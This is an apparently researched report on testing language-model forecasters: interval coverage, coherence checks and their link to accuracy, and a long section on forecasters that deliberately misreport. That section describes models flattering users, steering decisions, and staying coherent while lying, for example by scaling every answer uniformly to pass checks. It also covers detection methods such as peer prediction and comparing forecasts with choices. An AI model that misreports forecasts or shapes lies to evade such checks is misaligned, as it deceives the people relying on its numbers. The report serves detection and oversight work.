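Part of this fault was visible without the answers. Coverage could not have fallen from 63% to 59% if every 95% interval had contained the 90% interval for the same question. On at least about 4% of the questions, the 95% interval must have missed a true value that the 90% interval included. A nesting check would have found these cases. Some of them may not be strict contradictions, since the prompt did not ask for central intervals, and variation between runs may explain others. Perfect nesting would not have solved the main problem, which was that the intervals were far too narrow. Intervals that all nested could still have had coverage of only 63%, 63% and 64%.

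Comparing the two formats would have given a stronger warning. At the 90% level, the intervals from internal probabilities contained the answer 22 percentage points more often than the stated intervals did, so the two must have differed on at least 22% of the questions. A tester could have seen that difference without knowing any answers. The difference doesn't show which kind of interval is better. On the interval score, the intervals from internal probabilities did worse at the 90% level and better at the other two levels.

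Epstein and colleagues suggest that in each run a model uses only one slice of its distribution, and that the slice moves from run to run. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even intervals at very high levels will cover only about 65% of the true values. For the firm's sales, the lower end of the 90% interval would vary between about 74 and 96 from run to run, so repeating the question would reveal the fault. Under this theory, the tester can also correct the interval by collecting many runs and taking the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends. For the firm, this gives the correct interval, from 76.7 to 123.3. If the model always uses the same middle slice, however, the runs will agree and repeating the question won't reveal the fault.

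The correction Epstein and colleagues tested needs questions with known answers. It measures how far the true values lie outside the stated intervals on those questions, then widens the intervals on new questions by a margin based on those distances. This raised the coverage of the 99% intervals to about 99%. A manager who has no past questions of the same kind can't use this correction.

The models in Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark were newer and larger, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the best models of late 2026 are newer still. They answered 1,000 questions about real events. Their 90% intervals contained the true value between 61.5% of the time (DeepSeek v3.2) and 79.1% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three of the models for intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels. The intervals widened at higher levels, but not by enough, so the shortfall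 in coverage grew. Because the average widths still increased with the level, a tester could not have known from them that the intervals were too narrow.

One of their results suggests a check. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Large quantities may be harder to forecast, but a model may also choose the width of its interval partly by how the number looks. Changing the unit could show whether it does. If a model forecasts a city's future population as 2.3 to 2.5 million in one session and as 2,380,000 to 2,420,000 people in another, the second interval is a fifth as wide as the first, so at least one of them must be wrong.

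### Whether more coherent models forecast better

A model that reasons badly may both contradict itself and forecast badly. If so, a coherence score could help the manager choose between two models, even though it can't measure the coverage of either.

Paleka and colleagues tested this with yes/no questions about events after the models' training data ended, 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles. From these they built groups of related questions for each of ten checks, usually 200 groups per check from the platforms and 300 from the news. They had eight language models from 2024 answer the questions, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out any forecaster with a worse Brier score than one that always answers 50%.

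They then calculated the correlation between forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. In each pair of figures below, the first uses the logarithmic measure of violations and the second the measure in standard deviations. The second column gives the nearest equivalent for numerical forecasts.

| Rule | Numerical equivalent | Platform questions | News questions |
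| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Forecasts given a condition | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | Order of thresholds | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| A and "not A" total 100% | "At most" and "above" a threshold | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| The overall probability is the average over two cases | Mixing conditional forecasts | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
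| All ten rules together | | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

The rule about "A and B" predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but several other rules did not. On the news questions, forecasters that broke the rule about "not A" more badly were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The rule closest to quantile order and nesting predicted accuracy only moderately on the platform questions and weakly on the news questions.

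These correlations are imprecise because they come from few forecasters. The graphs that Paleka and colleagues published show 14 for the platform questions and 12 for the news questions. With 14 forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.87. With 12, a measured correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value from about −0.12 to 0.83. These ranges are too narrow, because some forecasters are based on the same model and so aren't independent. The 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations, so luck probably contributed to it.

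General ability could explain much of the pattern, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. They correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions, somewhat lower than those for all ten coherence rules together.

Researchers tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them more coherent. For each question, their program generated a few related ones, adjusted the answers until they agreed and kept the adjusted answer to the original question. The adjusted forecasts followed the rule used for the adjustment more closely, but they were not reliably more accurate or better at following other rules. Reconciliation is guaranteed to improve the total score of all the answers in a group, but the program kept only one of them, so this result doesn't contradict the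 guarantee.

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026) tested newer models and found a closer match between consistency and accuracy, but it used a different measure of consistency. It compared nine forecasting agents on 1,430 yes/no questions. A language model reviewed each agent's forecasts, looked for combinations that made little sense together and changed the probabilities. An agent's score is the average size of the change per forecast, in percentage points. Scores ranged from 0.96 for an agent built on Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the nine, to 2.04 for one built on Claude Sonnet 5, the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

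FutureSearch illustrates the method with an agent that gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These answers are coherent, but they imply an absurdly high 87.5% chance that Austria would be among the targets if Russia did invade such a country. The reviewing model needs to know something about Austria to notice this, so the score measures how plausible a language model finds the forecasts, not whether they are logically coherent. It may partly measure how far each agent's views differ from the reviewer's. The changes improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, four of them significantly, but this would also happen if the reviewer were adding knowledge of its own.

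The score showed statistically significant differences in 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while Brier scores showed them in only 22. The score is therefore more precise, but it may still rank the extra pairs incorrectly. For numerical forecasts, a reviewer of this kind could catch sales forecasts that are all 20% too high if it had the firm's history. It would probably miss spreads that are too narrow if it tends to be overconfident itself. FutureSearch also reports that leading agents rarely fail simple logical checks outright, so these checks may now do little to distinguish the best forecasters.

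In their experiment on stock returns, Andrews and Sarkar also found that the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that coherence and calibration are separate properties. They asked a Qwen reasoning model each of a set of factual questions 16 times and measured its confidence as the share of answers that agreed. Some questions had two steps, such as identifying a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Supplying the answer to the first step makes a question easier, so confidence should not fall, but it fell 31% of the time.

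When the model instead stated its confidence as a number, it broke this rule much less often, but only because it claimed to be nearly certain about almost everything. These stated confidences were much worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.778, against 0.251 for the measure based on repeated answers. Matta and colleagues exposed the problem with a different check, adding up the confidence the model stated for each of its different answers to a question. The totals should have been 100%, but they were off by an average of 506 percentage points.

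The evidence on whether calibration and coherence are independent is mixed. Asking Llama-3-8B to reason step by step reduced both its calibration error, by 22%, and its violations of the product rule, by 41%. In another comparison, a version of a larger Llama model with extra training on human preferences had a lower calibration error but larger violations. The figure of 31% also includes noise. If the model's true confidence were 70% on both versions of a question, confidence measured from 16 answers to each would still be lower on the second version about 42% of the time.

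These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate comparisons between models from comparisons within one model. Across models that differ widely in ability, coherence and accuracy rise together because the better models tend to make fewer mistakes of every kind. Within one model, a change in the prompt, the training or the way of measuring confidence can improve one without the other. A manager choosing between a weak model and a strong one can expect the strong one to have the better coherence score, although an ordinary benchmark would probably identify it too. There is much less evidence that the score can identify the better of two models with similar ability. The studies by Paleka and colleagues, FutureSearch, and Andrews and Sarkar also measured accuracy with Brier scores, which mix calibration with how much the forecaster knows, so a model can have a better Brier score than its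 rivals and still give intervals that are too narrow.

### Testing the link on quantile forecasts

A search found no study that compares coherence violations in language models' quantile forecasts with the coverage of those forecasts. FermiEval and Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark measured coverage, and the studies that linked coherence to accuracy used yes/no or binned questions.

Comparing one model's answers to different questions would fill this gap better than comparing models, because it provides more data and holds general ability constant. With 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant, and general ability could still explain it. Suppose instead that one model answers 1,000 numerical questions, each at several levels and in two units, and fails at least one check on 200 of them. If its 90% intervals cover 65% of true values on those 200 questions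 and 77% on the rest, the difference is 12 points with a standard error of 3.7, which is unlikely to be chance. The questions with failed checks may be harder, so the tester should also compare them with others of similar difficulty, judged for example by how widely other models disagree about the answer.

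## Forecasters that misreport on purpose

A forecaster that gives 240 for a total that will probably be 200 may have made an honest error, or it may be misreporting, which means that it expects 200 but reports 240. Better data can correct an honest error, but not a figure chosen for its effect on the reader. With a language model, the practical question is whether its answer changes when it has something to gain.

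### Reasons to misreport

A forecaster's simplest motive for misreporting is to please the user. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, attribute much of models' tendency to agree with users to training on human ratings, because raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. A model may forecast higher sales only because the manager asking mentioned hoping to lease a second warehouse.

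A forecaster may also want to influence a decision. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models a number between 0 and 1 and had them send a message about it to a reader. The reader wanted to act on the true number, but the prompt told the model that it would gain most if the reader acted on a slightly higher one. The difference, or bias, was at most 0.12. In game theory, a sender with this incentive is deliberately vague, and with a bias of 0.12 it should say little more than "low" or "high". The models mostly stated the true number plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to be honest made almost no difference.

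Scoring forecasters for accuracy can itself give them a motive to misreport. The following example adapts a case from Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). A manager will choose whichever of two plans is more likely to reach a sales target, and the true chances are 50% for plan A and 25% for plan B. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster expects to score ln 0.5 = −0.69, because the manager chooses A. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the manager chooses B, and the expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56. The forecaster does better by steering the manager to the worse but more predictable plan, and nobody will observe what plan A would have achieved.

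Contests also reward exaggeration. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a hidden coin toss determines whether every flip in a long series has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. The calibrated forecast is 1/2, but if one rival always forecasts 2/3 and another always forecasts 1/3, one of them will almost certainly win.

Finally, the forecast may affect the outcome. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasters that can influence the event. They count a forecast as honest if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after making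 it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability of a run once published. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably keep the bank open.

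Often the best-scoring forecast isn't honest. Suppose the true probability of an event is 24% plus a fifth of whatever the forecaster reports. The only honest report is 30%. But a report of 23.3% has a slightly lower expected Brier penalty, 0.207 against 0.210, although the true probability is then 28.7%. For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that make the best-scoring report as close to honest as they like, but the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. They prove that no scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes, so none can do it for a numerical forecast with three or more bins.

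Their remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. In each round, the forecaster chooses the best forecast for the probabilities that its previous forecast produced. In the example, the forecast starts at 50%, moves to 34%, then 30.8%, and settles at 30%. This makes the forecast honest but doesn't ensure that its effects are good. Suppose demand for a firm's products is normally distributed with a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation of $14 million, and the firm stocks only as much as its model forecasts it will sell. If the forecast is $80 million, the firm will sell exactly that amount 92% of the time. The forecast is coherent, but it costs the firm about $20 million in sales on average.

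Deliberate misreporting can be hard to tell from error. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) argues that models deceive even when the prompt gives them no reason to. Part of its evidence is that each model's wrong answers lean in the same direction whatever the size of the question. A forecaster with an unintentional bias would also err in one direction, so a consistent lean in sales forecasts would be weak evidence of intent.

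### Why a coherent falsehood passes

Suppose a forecaster believes a joint distribution P over every quantity the tester might ask about, but answers every question with the figure implied by a different distribution, Q. The answers are coherent by definition, because one distribution, Q, fits them all. A valid check is one that no coherent set of answers can fail, so these answers pass every valid check and the arbitrage profit is zero. This is true for any P and any Q, however many questions the tester asks.

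The checks do make misreporting harder. In the earlier example, two cities each have mean demand of 100,000 units. If the model raises only its forecast of the total, from 200,000 to 240,000, the cities' forecasts add up to 40,000 less than the total and the check fails. To pass, the model has to change its other answers as well. The table assumes that a strong and a weak economy are equally likely and that demand is even through the year.

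| Question | Honest answer | Answer that fits a total of 240,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean demand in each city | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Mean total in a strong economy | 220,000 | 264,000 |
| Mean total in a weak economy | 180,000 | 216,000 |
| Mean revenue at a fixed price of $5 | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Mean demand in the first quarter | 50,000 | 60,000 |

The model can produce the last column by multiplying every quantity by 1.2, as a forecaster with a uniform honest bias would. Adding a constant wouldn't work, because the parts would no longer sum to the total. If the models in the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues forecast demand in the same style and added 12,000 to each answer, the city forecasts would sum to 224,000, but the forecast total would be 212,000.

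Revisions are harder to fake because the new data come from actual demand, not from Q. A forecast of 240,000 units for the year implies 20,000 a month, but real demand averages 16,700. If the model treats the months as independent, each month's figures lower its forecast for the year by about 3,300, so the forecast falls to about 220,000 by the end of June. Revisions should average zero, so a steady run of reductions is suspicious. The model could avoid this pattern by forecasting from the start that the extra 40,000 units will come in December. That forecast passes every check, but it puts December at 57,000 units when the other months average 17,000, and the manager would ask why.

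### The odds of going unnoticed

Suppose the manager asks 20 linked questions, and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing the falsehood. The probability that the falsehood goes unnoticed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 44 questions, it falls below 1%.

It is optimistic to assume that slips on different questions are independent, because the same strategy produces all the answers. Suppose half of all misreporting models slip on 20% of questions and the other half never slip. The average slip rate is still 10%, but a 20-question check now misses 0.5 × 0.8²⁰ + 0.5, or about 51%, of the models. The manager cannot get this below 50% by adding questions.

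More capable models may mostly be able to misreport without becoming incoherent. They are better at working out what a false total implies for each part, and a model that follows a fixed rule such as "add 20%" can stay consistent without remembering other sessions. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges a strategic sender would use, the reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. The reasoning models could work out this subtler strategy, but they didn't use it unprompted.

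*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) provides some direct evidence on whether models keep their lies consistent. It reports how often models that had lied under instruction kept up the lie when asked one follow-up question. With the instruction in the user's message, GPT-4o stayed consistent in 173 of 244 cases (71%), o1-preview in 50 of 178 (28%) and a Gemini model in 23 of 544 (4%). With the instruction in the system prompt, o1 did so in 263 of 383 cases (69%). The differences don't follow capability in any simple way, and all these models are old. Staying consistent over one follow-up question is also much easier than over 20.

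A search found no experiment that ran coherence checks on forecasters that deliberately misreported. Paleka and colleagues tested systems built to forecast accurately. The 10% in the calculation above is therefore an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure for any model. A tester could measure it by instructing a model to inflate the sales total by 20% without being caught, asking the linked questions in separate sessions, and comparing its failures with those of the same model without that instruction. The comparison is needed because models fail some checks even when they aren't told to misreport.

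A tester can detect intent better by varying what the model has to gain. The manager could tell the model in some sessions that the firm will sign the lease if the forecast exceeds $110 million, and leave this out of the others. The forecasts should agree unless the firm's plan reveals something about demand. In the experiment with messages about a number, every model reported the exact truth when its interests matched the reader's. Comparing the sessions would miss a model that wants the lease signed and already knows that the firm is considering it.

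### Outcomes that arrive early

The best way to catch a coherent falsehood is to ask about linked quantities that resolve soon. In the table, the false total requires a first-quarter forecast of 60,000 units when the model expects 50,000. If the manager scores that forecast by squared error, in thousands of units, the misreport adds 100 to the model's expected penalty. If demand is independent across the two cities and across quarters, first-quarter demand has a standard deviation of about 7,000 units, so one miss of this size is only weak evidence of misreporting. But if the model inflates its forecasts for ten similar and independent products, the average error will be about 4.5 standard errors from zero.

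The model could instead report the first quarter honestly and keep the total at 240,000. The other three quarters must then average about 63,000, so the manager can see where the claimed growth would have to come from. This method works only if the early quantity is closely linked to the one that matters and is outside the model's influence. The model must also give more weight to its score than to the decision.

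Some tests that use outcomes are easy to cheat. A forecaster can achieve 90% coverage by giving an interval from zero to a trillion dollars nine times in ten and an impossible interval the tenth time. The interval score would penalise this heavily.

Forecasters can also manipulate calibration, though the method is less obvious. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, recount a theorem by Foster and Vohra, who showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to choose forecasts partly at random, because weather that always contradicts the forecast, as in the earlier example, defeats every non-random method. But the weather can't depend on a random draw that the forecaster hasn't yet made. The forecaster can stay calibrated by choosing at random between two neighbouring forecasts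 and moving both as errors build up.

Sandroni extended the result far beyond calibration in 2003. As *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) explains, if a perfectly informed forecaster is likely to pass a test, a completely uninformed one can also construct forecasts that are likely to pass it, whatever happens. Later work by Shmaya and others covers tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Paying forecasters raises a similar problem. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) cites a 2007 result by Olszewski and Sandroni that, if being an expert means knowing which model of the world is correct, no contract based on outcomes will attract every informed forecaster and deter uninformed ones.

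These theorems are about uninformed forecasters, but a forecaster that wants to mislead can also choose its forecasts to pass the test. The theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test in advance and that the tester allows for any process that could generate the outcomes. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* relaxes the second assumption and constructs a test that an uninformed forecaster can't be sure of passing, provided both sides know that the order of the outcomes carries no information. Olszewski and Sandroni construct such a test without that restriction, but the forecaster has to hand over a complete theory at the start, including what it would forecast after events that never happen.

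Testing several forecasters together also helps. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the group gives, such as days when one says 30% and another says 60%. An informed forecaster always passes. If the group includes an informed forecaster, an uninformed one has a chance of passing only in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

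### Comparing independent forecasters

The manager can compare forecasters with each other before the outcome is known. If five models from different developers forecast totals near 200,000 units and a sixth forecasts 240,000, the difference needs an explanation. The sixth forecast may reflect information the others lack, so all the models should be given the same documents. They should also have no common interest in the answer. Five runs of one model are a poor substitute for models from different developers, since a motive that affects one run probably affects them all.

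Hudson uses competition to remove forecasters' motive to steer a decision. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so a more predictable plan raises everyone's accuracy without raising anyone's score. The manager judges each plan by the most favourable forecast it receives. If one forecaster reports 20% for plan A and a second honestly reports 50%, the manager still chooses A. The first forecaster's expected logarithmic score is then −0.92 and the second's is −0.69, so trying to steer the decision lowers the first one's relative score by 0.22. Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters, the manager chooses the best plan in every equilibrium, meaning any situation where no forecaster could gain by changing only its own report. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson's experiments use only a toy environment.

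Peer prediction rewards a forecaster for what its answer reveals about other forecasters' answers. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. If a share x of respondents give an answer, and respondents typically predicted a share of y, that answer scores ln(x/y). A separate term rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of respondents say that sales will exceed $109 million, but everyone predicted 25%. That answer scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and the opposite answer scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do. Respondents therefore see their own true view as the one most likely to be more common than the group predicts, so reporting it gives them the highest expected score if everyone else is honest too.

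*Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) adapts the idea to numbers. Each forecaster reports its own reading and a distribution for what another forecaster will report. The mechanism picks a random partner and draws an interval of random width around the forecaster's figure. If the partner's figure falls inside the interval but their two distributions differ by more than a set amount, the forecaster loses a point. A proper scoring rule also scores the forecaster's distribution against the partner's figure. Suppose a model's data point to 100 but it reports 120. A partner whose data point to 120 might predict that others will report about 110, while the model predicts about 100. The model loses a point for the mismatch. If it also misreports its distribution, it does worse under the proper scoring rule.

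This version needs only two forecasters but relies on strong assumptions. The forecasters must share the same prior beliefs, have errors that are independent given the truth, and expect each other to be honest. The designer must also know how far the distributions of two honest forecasters with similar readings can differ. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) judges the assumptions behind the original form of peer prediction unlikely to hold in most real applications, and adds that honesty may not be the equilibrium with the highest payoff.

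A forecaster with a stake in the decision may also accept a lower score to influence it. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that large enough rewards can outweigh this stake, but can't outweigh the power to influence the evaluator. Each forecaster's reward should therefore depend on an answer key that its own report didn't help produce. For example, if the manager scores a forecaster against the average forecast, that average should exclude the forecaster's own report.

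### Peer prediction on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests peer prediction on 37,079 questions from exams and similar sources. A separate and often much smaller model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer doubles the probability from 10% to 20%, it scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

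In one experiment, two copies of the same model answered each question, one honestly and one with instructions to deceive. The share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher ranged from 44% to 81% across 36 pairings of expert and participant. With a 360-million-parameter expert and participants over eight times its size, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions. Qiu and colleagues find that resistance to deception generally grows as the participants become larger relative to the expert, but the pairings vary a lot. The lowest share came from a 3-billion-parameter expert with 7-billion-parameter participants, and the highest from an expert larger than the participants.

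The method's results depend on how many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when half were deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. This is a serious limitation for the manager, because copies of one model with the same motive would all be deceptive.

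Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train a 3-billion-parameter model not to give in to users. For each true/false question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction, and they scored the responses against one another with the truth serum. The training did not use the correct answers. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Without the reward for accurate predictions, the improvement disappeared.

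These figures come from a single training run, and Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the theory behind them. On yes/no questions, a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe earns as much as an honest group, so the method relies on the model starting out mostly honest. A unanimous group earns no reward and learns nothing, even if every member is repeating the user's opinion. Neither this experiment nor the one by Qiu and colleagues involved forecasts of numbers.

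### Comparing forecasts with choices

Comparing a forecaster's stated probabilities with its actions can reveal misreporting. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) based two tests on this idea in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave descriptions of patients from four medical settings, 200 per setting, to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with five repetitions. The model stated the probability that the patient had a condition in one session, and in another chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

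The first test checks whether the model's choice contains information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and diagnoses it in 20 of them. If the diagnoses add no information, those 20 should have the condition no more often than the other 80. The model fails the test if they have it more often. All 16 combinations of model and medical setting failed, mostly by a modest amount. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. Noise may explain part of this reduction, because a choice made in a separate session acts as a second measurement of the same belief.

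The second test checks whether choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version of the rule, and one, Llama on children with fever, failed. The manager can use this test before any outcome is known, whereas the first test requires past cases with true diagnoses.

Yamin and colleagues prove that, if the tester assumes nothing about the model's goals, the two tests together cover everything that stated beliefs and choices can reveal. They also point out that a sophisticated deceiver could pass both. A model that wants the firm to lease the second warehouse can forecast high sales and recommend the lease, and the two will agree. The manager would learn more from a choice in which the model has no obvious stake and a false forecast would be costly, such as how much stock to order for the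 first quarter.
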